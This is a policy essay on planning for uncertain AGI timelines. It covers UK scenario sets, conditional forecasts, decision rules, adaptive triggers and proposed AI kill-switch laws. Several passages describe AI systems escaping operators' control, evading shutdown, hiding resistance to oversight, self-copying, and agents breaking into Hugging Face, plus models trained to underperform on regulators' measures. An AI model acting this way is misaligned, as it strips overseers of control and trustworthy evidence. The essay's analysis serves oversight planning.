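A panel's average forecast can have a wide interval because its members disagree, even if each of them is confident. Suppose half of a panel is sure that AGI will arrive before 2030 and the other half is sure that it won't arrive until after 2060. On average, the panel gives a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived by any given year from 2030 to 2060. This looks like indecision, although nobody on the panel expects AGI to arrive in, say, 2045. Anyone using the forecast would need to see the individual answers and ask what the two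 halves disagree about.

Even a wide range can miss the answer. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were right about half as often as they seem to have expected. If AI forecasters are similarly overconfident, a range that they say has an 80% chance of containing the date of AGI may have a much lower chance of containing it. The range may need to extend both earlier and later, since forecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress on tests, while many older predictions gave dates for AGI that were too early.

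Forecasts still have some value, and some dates are still more likely than others. A range from 2028 to 2060 is a good reason to reject confident claims that AGI will arrive next year or that nobody alive today will see it. But the range doesn't justify assuming that AGI is far away, or planning for the midpoint, 2044.

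## How to build scenarios and attach probabilities

A government that can't narrow its range of dates for AGI can still divide the range into a few distinct scenarios, test its plans in each and look for early signs of which one is coming. Britain's Government Office for Science has produced two sets of such scenarios. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents the first, which the Office wrote quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. The Office issued the second in June 2026.

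### From 32 combinations to five worlds

In 2023 the Office looked for factors that would matter greatly to AI's future and were hard to predict. After consulting more than 70 experts, it settled on five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It then described two extremes for each factor in 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations.

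Some of those combinations make little sense. For instance, AI with very limited abilities is unlikely to run most of the economy. The Office compared each extreme with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative, and the Office turned these into stories.

A single mistake in the comparison step can rule out many possible futures. If analysts wrongly decide that two extremes can't occur together, they remove eight of the 32 combinations, a quarter of the total, because the other three factors can combine in eight ways.

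### The worlds in the 2026 set

For the update, the Government Office for Science added job losses as a sixth factor, since firms can use AI widely without laying off many people. It scored each factor from 1 to 5 and placed five scenarios on three paths, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030. The scores are relative, so a 1 for capability still means AI much more capable than today's.

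| World | Progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have equally capable AI and differ mainly in who can get access to it, so a government that tracked only the pace of progress couldn't tell them apart. In both, AI writes nearly all code but still needs people for open-ended work such as negotiation. In Slow Burn, AI shares fall in 2028, many start-ups collapse, and AI spreads about as fast as electricity did. In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips, and businesses turn to cheaper models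 that anyone can download. Chinese AI becomes the usual choice outside the United States and Europe. More people lose their jobs than in Slow Burn, criminals run automated cyberattacks that last for weeks, and some AI systems escape their operators' control and evade shutdown.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both have AI that can complete projects that would take a person a month. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work, and AI spreads as fast as smartphones did. In Transformation Economy, most work no longer involves people, two American companies supply nearly everyone with AI, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. Productivity soars, but the British economy barely benefits because unemployed people spend less and profits go abroad.

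In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive work from 2029. The US government and the leading American companies jointly control the best systems. Close allies get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. The leading system has learned to resist human control and hides this well enough that officials have put it in charge of critical infrastructure.

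The Office's economic assumptions are cautious. In Augmented Growth, the "economic boom" could enlarge the economy by as much as a third during the 2030s, which is only 2.9% a year. Even in Take-Off, growth by 2030 matches the boom after the Second World War, although it could go much higher later. None of the five worlds covers what a government would do if Erdil and Besiroglu were right and growth passed 30% a year.

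The set also has no world in which very capable AI spreads slowly, the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The Office acknowledges that this could happen but generally assumes that people will use AI more as it improves. Its earlier set included a similar world, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability but only 2 for use. A department that relied on the new set could miss an obvious way for its plans to fail, such as paying for excellent medical AI that hospitals aren't ready to use. It would be sensible to add a sixth world to cover this.

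### The 2023 worlds three years later

The 2023 set has had three of its seven years. The table compares each world with events up to late 2026.

| World in the 2023 set | What has happened |
|---|---|
| **AI Disappoints:** progress is slow and investors lose interest | AI improved quickly, and the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
| **AI "Wild West":** many countries and groups run moderately capable AI | China now leads in models that anyone can download, but a few American companies still make the best ones |
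| **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** narrow AI systems automate jobs and the public objects | General-purpose AI has become the main concern, and only about a quarter of British firms use any AI |
| **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** powerful open models cause harm through misuse and accidents | Serious accidents have happened, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own |
| **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** AI becomes too general to test fully and spreads everywhere | METR can't reliably measure the best models, but AI is far from being everywhere |

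Four of the five worlds have partly arrived, and the fifth looks wrong so far. The set was therefore useful as a list of problems to prepare for. Its accuracy is harder to judge, because the Office said that the real future would probably contain elements of all five worlds, and almost any future would fit that description.

When the Office revised its scenarios, it replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. It turned AI Disrupts the Workforce into Transformation Economy and raised the adoption score from 3 to 5, because widespread job losses would require many firms to use AI. In 2023 it had deliberately left out mostly favourable scenarios, but this time it added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth.

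The Office also published the first set late, in April 2025, though it is dated January 2024. Even if AI's time horizon was doubling only every seven months, it would have more than quadrupled in those 15 months. Departments need new scenarios at least every year while AI changes this quickly.

### The dispute over probabilities

The Office doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. It argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows what will happen or even the range of possible outcomes. More data and calculation can't produce reliable odds under this kind of uncertainty.

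*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) traces scenario planning to RAND's failed attempts to model nuclear war mathematically after 1945. In its first attempt, RAND recommended sending ageing bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defences, ignoring the lives of the pilots. Herman Kahn, who later co-wrote *The Year 2000*, decided that planners should instead learn from imagined case histories, because nobody had experience of nuclear war.

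Forecasters reply that planners who refuse to state probabilities still assume them implicitly. Suppose a £100 million programme would prevent £1 billion of harm, but only if AI caused sudden mass unemployment. On average, the programme is worth its cost if the chance of such unemployment is above 10%. A minister who rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower, while one who approves it either thinks the chance is higher or is willing to pay extra for safety.

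The choice of scenarios can also imply a probability. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 set, it treated highly capable AI as certain and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That choice is understandable, because these three put the most pressure on a health service. But the exercise gave no weight to slow progress, so it couldn't be used to identify plans that would fail if AI stalled, such as training fewer radiologists.

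There is also evidence that precise probabilities carry useful information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) studied 888,328 forecasts about world politics and found that rounding the probabilities into the broad categories that analysts often express in words made them less accurate. Those forecasts mostly covered much shorter periods than AGI planning does, so a precise probability for 2040 may not deserve the same trust.

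Scenario planners also have a good practical objection, which is that probabilities only add up to 100% if the categories cover every case without overlapping. The five British worlds overlap, and the future could move from one to another, so giving Slow Burn a 20% chance would mean very little. Probabilities are easier to attach to the three paths of progress, because a forecaster can define where one stops and the next begins. The forecasters seem right to attach probabilities to broad paths like these, though the Office seems right to leave them off complete stories.

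### Turning a story into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock think scenarios give planners too wide a view and individual forecasts give them too narrow a view. They propose breaking each scenario into a set of questions about the near future whose answers would show whether the world was heading toward it.

Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?" passes, but "Will China threaten American interests?" does not. The growth question was chosen as one sign of Triumphant China, a RAND scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050. China's economy grew by about 5% that year. That hardly rules out the scenario, but several such answers would be a reason to reconsider how likely it is.

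The advantage of this method over an ordinary list of warning signs is that planners learn something before an event happens, for example when good forecasters raise their estimate of its probability from 10% to 20%. Fixed questions also make it harder to see only the evidence that fits a favourite story. A varied cluster of questions guards against relying on one sign that turns out not to matter, which is a danger because experts are poor at judging the importance of current events. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at recognising which events would later seem historic.

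A cluster for the British worlds might contain these questions, which are only illustrations:

| Question | What a yes would suggest |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, will METR publish a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours, using tasks that people have actually timed? | Progress isn't slowing |
| At the end of 2027, will the best model that anyone can download be within 5 points of the best private one on Epoch's index? | Open Frontier is more likely than Transformation Economy |
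| Will official figures for 2027 show that more than 40% of British firms use AI? | Adoption is faster than in Slow Burn |
| Will British unemployment average more than 7% in the last quarter of 2029? | Transformation Economy or Take-Off is more likely |

At the current pace, 5 points on Epoch's index is about four months of progress. Transformation Economy assumes that downloadable models lag by around 18 months, or about 21 points. The last question needs the most care, because an ordinary recession could also push unemployment above 7%.

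*Future Indices* (2020), by Page, Aiken and Murdick, was an early attempt to connect crowd forecasts to scenarios in this way. Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus have a newer version called *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Planners agree on the topic, write scenarios, and break them into the forces behind them and the signals each force would produce. They turn the signals into forecasting questions and keep the most informative ones. They revise the scenarios as the forecasts change, then brief policymakers in time for the next budget or plan.

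A cluster of questions is of little use unless people are still answering them when the evidence arrives, and it is difficult to keep forecasting going that long. Several thousand people contributed forecasts to the RAND programme behind this method and its two predecessors, but RAND has now closed the programme.

### Forecasts that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. It can show which evidence would change people's minds, and therefore which test a government should pay for.

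METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2025 with eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether progress would become at least three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year during those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to meet this test.

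The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5.

The superforecasters' answers also reveal what they thought of the condition. By the rules of probability,

P(A) = P(A if C) × P(C) + P(A if not C) × (1 − P(C))

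where A is the threefold acceleration and C is AI's success at month-long projects. If one person gave the superforecasters' median answers, the first product, 18% × P(C), couldn't be more than 8%. That person must therefore have thought AI had at most a 44% chance of passing the test. Group medians don't have to obey this rule exactly, but the calculation suggests that much of the disagreement was about whether AI would get that far.

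The experts barely changed their answer, either because they already expected AI to pass or because they thought passing wouldn't matter much. Both groups would have learned little from success at day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected it by 2027. A government choosing between the two tests should therefore pay for the month-long one, even though it would cost far more to run.

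The participants also disagreed about the chances of extreme events, and better tests wouldn't resolve that disagreement. They considered four events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but the gap remained. They disagreed about what fast progress would do to the world, as did the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey.

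With just 18 participants, these figures are only suggestive. On some questions, individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The written explanations also suggest that participants understood the acceleration differently. The experts generally took it to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

Sarma and colleagues want governments to ask conditional questions about their own choices, because a minister can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change it. But forecasters might expect higher unemployment in countries that pass large retraining programmes simply because governments pass them when unemployment is rising. Governments should therefore ask what would happen if the programme were adopted for some unrelated reason, such as winning a vote by a narrow margin.

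### A worked estimate

A probability tree combines several such judgements. The one below estimates the chance of a transformed economy by 2045, meaning one where AI does at least half of the work people were paid to do in 2026. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a planner defines three paces of progress by what AI can do by 2035. At the slow pace, AI still can't do most of a remote worker's tasks. At the steady pace it can do most of them, and at the fast pace it outperforms experts at almost all cognitive work. For each pace, the planner estimates the chance that AI will have spread widely enough by 2045 to transform the economy.

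| Pace of progress | Chance of this pace | Chance of wide diffusion at this pace | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Steady | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Fast | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **36%** |

The 40% for slow progress comes from two more guesses, an 80% chance that AI needs a breakthrough to get much further and a 50% chance that none comes by 2035. For simplicity, progress counts as slow only if both are true.

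The total of 36% is the least useful number here, because different guesses would change it a lot. Changing one guess at a time to see how much the total moves is more useful.

| What changes | Cautious value | Bold value | Chance of a transformed economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs a breakthrough | 100% | 60% | 32% to 40% |
| The breakthrough comes by 2035 | 25% | 75% | 27% to 45% |
| Progress is fast if it isn't slow | one in six | one in two | 32% to 40% |
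| Wide diffusion if progress is slow | 0% | 20% | 32% to 40% |
| Wide diffusion if progress is steady | 20% | 60% | 28% to 44% |
| Wide diffusion if progress is fast | 60% | 100% | 32% to 40% |

The timing of the breakthrough matters most, closely followed by diffusion under steady progress. But some guesses could easily be wrong together. If regulators and managers are slower than expected at one pace of progress, they will probably be slower at the others too. Changing all three diffusion figures together moves the total from 20% to 52%, and changing the three figures for breakthroughs and pace together moves it from 19% to 53%. In this example, a government that studied only AI's progress would miss about half of what it needed to know.

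If all six guesses change together, the answer ranges from 7% to 71%, which supports the Office's reluctance to publish a single number. A planner can still use the tree to see which guesses deserve more research.

The tree also shows how much an early answer to one question would change the forecast. One such question is whether METR will publish a 160-hour time horizon by the end of 2027, which is roughly what a 16-hour horizon would reach by then if it doubled every four months. Suppose the chance of a yes is 10% if progress is slow, 50% if it is steady and 90% if it is fast. A yes would raise the chance of fast progress from 20% to 43% and the chance of a transformed economy from 36% to 54%, while a no would cut the chance of a transformed economy to 23%. Forecasters needn't pursue questions whose answers would barely change these probabilities.

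### What detailed stories are good for

Planners need a story detailed enough to follow a particular welfare programme month by month, because a tree can show that mass unemployment is possible but not that the programme would run out of money. The Office suggests asking how a policy would perform in each world, who would gain or lose, and what officials would have to change now to make it work.

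Suppose a government plans a two-year course that retrains redundant office workers as care workers, and pays for it out of income tax.

| World | What happens to the course |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Few people lose their jobs outside a handful of fields, and many places stay empty |
| Open Frontier | Managers in finance and technology apply too, but care work pays them far less than their old jobs |
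| Augmented Growth | Most people keep their jobs and need short lessons in directing AI instead of a new career |
| Transformation Economy | Applications surge just as falling wages and lost jobs cut income tax revenue |
| Take-Off | Mass lay-offs come too suddenly for a two-year course to help |

The table shows faults that an average forecast would not show. The course is too long, its size is fixed, and its funding shrinks when demand is highest. The planners could offer shorter courses, add places automatically as redundancies rise, and find funding that doesn't depend on wages. They could then test these changes against shocks that appear in none of the five worlds, such as care homes freezing recruitment.

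They could also work backwards from a future they want, which the Office calls backcasting. This can reveal decisions that are due long before the problem is visible. If the goal were that by 2030 every worker made redundant would start a course within a month, colleges might need to hire teachers in 2028, and the finance ministry might have to approve the money in 2027.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more useful but less likely to come true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will outperform experts at almost all cognitive work by 2030. Take-Off adds four details: American companies form a partnership with their government, China nationalises its AI industry, the leading system hides its real goals, and somebody leaks a memo about it. If each detail has a 50% chance given everything before it, the whole scenario has a chance of 10% × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%.

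Readers may still find the full story more believable than the bare statement about AI's ability, because each event seems to explain the next. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In Scoblic and Tetlock's example, people might think a war with China triggered by a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. That is impossible, because a war triggered by such a clash is also a war with China.

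Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A minister who finds the leaked memo far-fetched may dismiss Take-Off altogether, including the 10% chance of AI that outperforms experts, even though the memo is only one detail in a story that illustrates that possibility.

When a story exposes a fault in a plan, planners should remove one detail at a time and check whether the fault remains. In Transformation Economy, the retraining course would run short of money whether two companies or twenty supplied the AI, and whether or not the profits went abroad. The same shortfall would occur in any world where many people lost their jobs and income tax still paid for the course. Such a world is much more likely than the specific one in the story.

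## How to choose policies when the range stays wide

A government can choose a policy without settling which view of AGI is right, but it needs a rule for comparing policies that do best in different scenarios. Several such rules exist, and they can lead to opposite choices from the same facts.

### Three policies in three worlds

Suppose a government is considering three policies. It could wait until AI's effects are clear. It could build capacity, which means hiring experts, paying for independent tests and passing laws that let it move quickly later. Or it could act at full scale now, with strict safety rules and a large income-support programme.

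The table gives invented costs in billions of pounds. Each cost is the price of the policy plus the harm it fails to prevent. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much more the policy costs than the best of the three in that world.

| Policy | AI stalls | Steady progress | Rapid change | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 20 (10) | 100 (80) | 28 | 80 |
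| Build capacity | 4 (4) | 10 (0) | 50 (30) | 15.6 | 30 |
| Act at full scale now | 25 (25) | 15 (5) | 20 (0) | 20 | 25 |

Expected value is the average result, weighted by the probability of each world. The table's expected costs assume a 40% chance of a stall, 40% of steady progress and 20% of rapid change. By this rule, the government should build capacity. But the government needs to know both the costs and the probabilities to apply the rule, and a modest change in the probabilities can change which policy is best. If the chance of rapid change were above about 30%, with the rest split equally between the other two worlds, acting now would have a lower expected cost than building capacity. Experts' estimates of the probabilities for AI progress differ by much more than those ten percentage points.

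Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities. The government finds each policy's largest possible regret and picks the policy for which it is smallest. Here that policy is acting now, because its largest regret is £25 billion spent on a threat that never came. But the rule would select the same policy even if the chance of rapid change were one in a million.

The rule's choice can also depend on policies nobody would adopt. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth policy, closing down existing AI oversight, which would save £10 billion if AI stalled but be disastrous otherwise. In a stall, acting now would then cost £35 billion more than the best policy. Its largest regret would exceed the £30 billion for building capacity, so the rule would switch to building capacity, although neither policy had changed.

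### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

In 1982, some researchers at RAND built computer models of combat. While a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptical colleagues challenged them to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models offered insight, not predictions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND later developed robust decision making, a way to use models that can't predict. Analysts run a model many times with different assumptions, find the conditions in which a plan fails, and improve the plan. They want a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

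An early study compared ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions in 1,611 simulated futures. The futures all matched history from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. A carbon tax alone did best if climate damage was small and clean technology spread easily. A tax combined with subsidies did better in most other conditions, and where it did worse, the difference was fairly small. The researchers then used a computer to search for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion, but found none.

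Robust decision making requires a list of policies, a definition of failure, a plausible range for each unknown, and a model that connects them. People don't have to agree on probabilities. Someone who expects a stall and someone who expects rapid change can use the same results to see which beliefs would justify each policy.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends this approach for AI, arguing that designing policies against thousands of scenarios makes more sense than preparing at length for the few most likely ones. This is good advice, but the results depend on the quality of the model. A model that leaves out the research feedback loop, for example, won't produce a fast takeoff however many times it is run. The climate study could check its model against fifty years of data, but no such record exists for AGI.

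### Plans that can change

In the invented example, a robustness test would show that building capacity fails under rapid change, because the government has the right tools but starts using them too late. The government could fix this by adding a trigger, which is an observable result, chosen in advance, that starts a planned action or review. Suppose monitoring costs an extra £1 billion in every world, but starting early saves £23 billion under rapid change. The plan would then cost £5 billion in a stall, £11 billion under steady progress and £28 billion under rapid change.

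Its expected cost is £12 billion and its largest regret is £8 billion, so it beats all three original policies by both rules. The £3.6 billion reduction in expected cost is its option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

Some security analysts want national strategy to preserve option value. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. Despite its title, RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects.

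London's flood defences show how an adaptive plan works in practice. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, describe the method:

1. Choose something to measure, such as the sea level at the mouth of the Thames.
2. Find the level at which the present defences would no longer be good enough.
3. Estimate how long it would take to plan and build better ones.
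4. Use the measured trend to predict when the sea will reach that level.
5. Count back from that date to find when to decide, then decide earlier still in case the trend is wrong.

The planners also keep their options open by reserving land for defences they may never build and proposing foundations strong enough to carry higher walls later.

Even this careful plan allowed too little time for planning some defences. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the time needed has risen from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The Agency also moved the deadline for deciding how to replace the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040, and kept every option open until then. It reviews the evidence every five years, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. If AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 33,000-fold between reviews.

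### Two years of law-making

A measure that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. If a law takes that long to pass and enforce, Parliament must start work when the measure is at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. In general,

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(L/d)

where L is the lead time and d is the doubling time.

Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place before AI reaches a time horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. The table shows when the government would have to start work on them.

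| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Trigger if the response takes two years | Trigger if it takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 295-fold | 7 hours | 980 hours |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 31 hours | 1,190 hours |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 186 hours | 1,490 hours |

At the fastest rate, the government should have started when the horizon reached seven hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026. At the middle rate, it should start at 31 hours, double the longest horizon that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May. If METR also took four months to test a model and publish the result, the government would have to start at about 16 hours instead.

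A cautious government might set its trigger for the fastest plausible rate, as the Thames planners do. But if the true doubling time were seven months, a seven-hour trigger would start the work nearly three years too soon. The government could reduce this problem by passing a law and hiring staff in advance, which would shorten its response and let it wait for much stronger evidence. It would then need tests that can measure horizons of about 1,000 hours, which also take time to develop.

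Some policies take much longer to put in place than others. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes a June 2026 order by President Trump that gave federal agencies 30- and 60-day deadlines to strengthen their cybersecurity. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Officials can therefore base an order to agencies on a recent test result, but a new law usually takes so long that legislators have to rely on forecasts.

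### What should count as a trigger

Sarma and colleagues would choose each policy's trigger to suit the problem it addresses. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Policies on jobs can respond to lay-offs and falling wages. Support for research and training should continue whatever the latest forecasts show, since stopping and starting is expensive.

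The two proposed triggers, multiweek software projects and the automation of more than half of AI research, both need more exact definitions. Whether Anthropic has reached the second depends on the measure. Claude writes more than half of the company's code, but in August it "led" well under half of its research and development. The software trigger also needs a stated success rate.

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, and prefer triggers that lead to a reassessment. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, and none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically.

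A reassessment is easy to postpone, however. As a compromise, the trigger could automatically start a 60-day review, with a modest default measure, such as weekly reporting by AI companies, taking effect if ministers made no decision. Ministers could still choose something else, but they could no longer keep the existing policy by doing nothing.

### Which measures depend on the pace

Measures that would be useful in every world can start now. Others can be prepared now and used only if AI advances quickly.

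| Measure | How much its value depends on pace | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Little | Start at full scale |
| Reporting of automated research | Moderately | Require reports |
| Emergency powers | Greatly | Pass the law and practise using it |
| Income support | Greatly | Build the payment system and start small |
| Tax reform | Greatly | Draft it and set the conditions for using it |

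**Independent evaluation** helps a government buy reliable AI for hospitals if progress stalls, and can warn of danger if progress continues. A report that California's government published on 16 November 2026 recommends that licensed organisations continuously test advanced models. These organisations would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would be a substantial change, since most of the evidence in METR's public report on Anthropic was redacted.

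**Reporting automated research** takes little effort and would show whether the feedback loop is speeding up. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the Californian proposals would make companies disclose how much computing power they use for automated research. The state could limit that computing if it posed a catastrophic risk. The proposals build on SB 53, a 2025 California law, and would also cut the deadline for reporting serious safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or to 24 hours if catastrophe was imminent.

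**Emergency powers** may never be needed, but a government can't create them during an emergency. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to report an incident and that defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee.

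The bill followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents but might not have covered it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems a company offers to others. The attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. A fast takeoff would also begin inside a company, so the bill would miss one of the cases where a shutdown power might matter most.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals for AI kill switches don't make clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. California's report addresses part of this objection. State officials could issue an order on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the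 least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift it when the danger passed, and investigate what happened.

The Californian plan would also have independent experts regularly test whether a model could resist being shut down or copy itself to other computers. According to the report, a model already running on outside servers would be hard to disable. An emergency power is therefore much less useful after a model has spread. The state can't use any of these new powers yet because the proposals still need legislation.

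**Income support** can follow job losses only if the payment system already exists. Sarma and colleagues note that retraining programmes, unemployment insurance and benefits that follow workers between jobs take years of legislative and administrative work. Korinek suggests a small basic income that governments could increase when necessary. Paying 50 million adults £10 a month, for example, would cost £6 billion a year. That is a lot to spend on a precaution, but people would still receive the money if AI stalled, and the government would already have everyone's bank details if it needed to raise the payment.

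**Tax reform** is the easiest of these measures to get wrong by acting early. A heavy tax on AI would raise little if AI stalled, and could discourage useful investment. But waiting until wages collapsed would leave the government short of money just when it had to support the unemployed. Parliament could pass a tax now that took effect only if workers' share of national income stayed below, say, 50% for two years. Korinek also proposes that expert teams regularly update the probability of each scenario, which would help governments notice when such conditions were outdated.

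### What preparation costs

Sarma and colleagues set out the case against planning mainly for early AGI. Strict rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, make it harder to use AI for defence, and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. A planner could also justify almost any expense by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

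The usual reply, that preparing too early is a much smaller mistake than preparing too late, is convincing for testing and monitoring, which are fairly cheap and easy to stop, but not for every precaution. In the invented example, rapid change has to be likely enough for acting at full scale to have a lower expected cost than building capacity. A government that refuses to estimate probabilities at all therefore has no obvious point at which to stop spending on precautions.

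Rules can also outlast the conditions they were written for. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the computing cost of training a model to a given ability fell fourfold each year, a model as capable as one at the threshold would cost $25 million after one year and fall outside the law. Regular reviews and expiry dates would help, though companies that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it.

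Letting places try different rules is another protection. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress on audits and incident reporting, would originally have barred US states from imposing new obligations in these areas. According to Broadband Breakfast, an outline published on 19 November would instead let them keep stricter laws. A single national rule is simpler for companies, but if it is a bad one, it affects the whole country and nobody can see how an alternative would have worked.

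### How triggers and flexible plans fail

A company that wants to avoid regulation might delay a test, keep its best model for internal use, or train a model to do badly on the measure that regulators watch. Governments can make this harder by using several measures and giving independent testers access to unreleased models. Each extra measure adds a chance of a false alarm, so it makes sense to require agreement among several measures before taking any expensive action.

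Politicians may ignore a trigger even if nobody has gamed it. That reduces the value of an adaptive plan but needn't eliminate it. In the invented example, a working trigger would save £23 billion if change were rapid, which has a 20% chance. Monitoring costs £1 billion whether or not change is rapid, so it would pay for itself if the trigger worked more than about 22% of the time when it was needed. Including the cost of false alarms would raise that figure.

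A plan made for every future may also suit none of them well. The adaptive plan isn't the best choice in any of the three worlds. It costs £5 billion more than waiting if AI stalls and £8 billion more than acting now if change is rapid. Like an insurance premium, this extra cost seems reasonable when it is small compared with the losses the plan prevents.

Choosing a policy is harder when different worlds call for opposite actions, as in the dispute over whether to restrict the most dangerous models. A government could delay a model's release and see what evaluators find, because it can lift a restriction later but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Releasing only part of the model wouldn't be a useful compromise. But a long delay could let a few companies gain power that would also be hard to take back.

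Writing a detailed scenario can help reveal such conflicts. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for handling AGI run into difficulties when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. For instance, giving an official the power to shut down a model might look sound until the story reaches a point where the official must decide whether to use it and has no independent evidence that the model is dangerous. A policy that works in one story isn't necessarily robust, but if it fails in every plausible story, that is a good reason to drop it.

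### Slowing AI to gain time

All these plans take the pace of AI as given, but governments could also try to change it. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, AI's time horizon would grow 8-fold instead of 64-fold during two years of law-making. A government preparing for a horizon of 2,000 hours could then start work on the law when the horizon is 250 hours instead of 31. This would help as much as passing the law in half the time. Unlike the short pauses of 2026, a lasting slowdown would also give governments more time before every later threshold.

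Supporters argue that during this time researchers could develop better tests, courts could settle who pays for AI's mistakes, and governments could see how today's systems affect jobs before more capable ones arrive. A slowdown would also preserve options, since speeding up later is usually easier than undoing a disaster.

But slowing AI would delay its benefits, including any medicines it helped to discover. If AI was going to stall anyway, a government might delay these benefits for little gain. Some dangers may appear only in more capable systems, so studying today's models for longer might not reveal them. Chips and new methods could also accumulate during a slowdown and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. And if a rival country kept going, the slower country would lose influence over how people used the most capable systems.

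The argument for slowing down is therefore strongest when the slowdown targets a particular danger and researchers have specific questions to answer in the time gained. California's proposed limits on computing for automated research may be an example, because they could slow the feedback loop while leaving hospitals free to use the AI they already have. If California acts alone, that research might move elsewhere, but the state could still learn whether companies' reports are accurate enough to enforce such a limit. A national law or a treaty would also depend on accurate reports.
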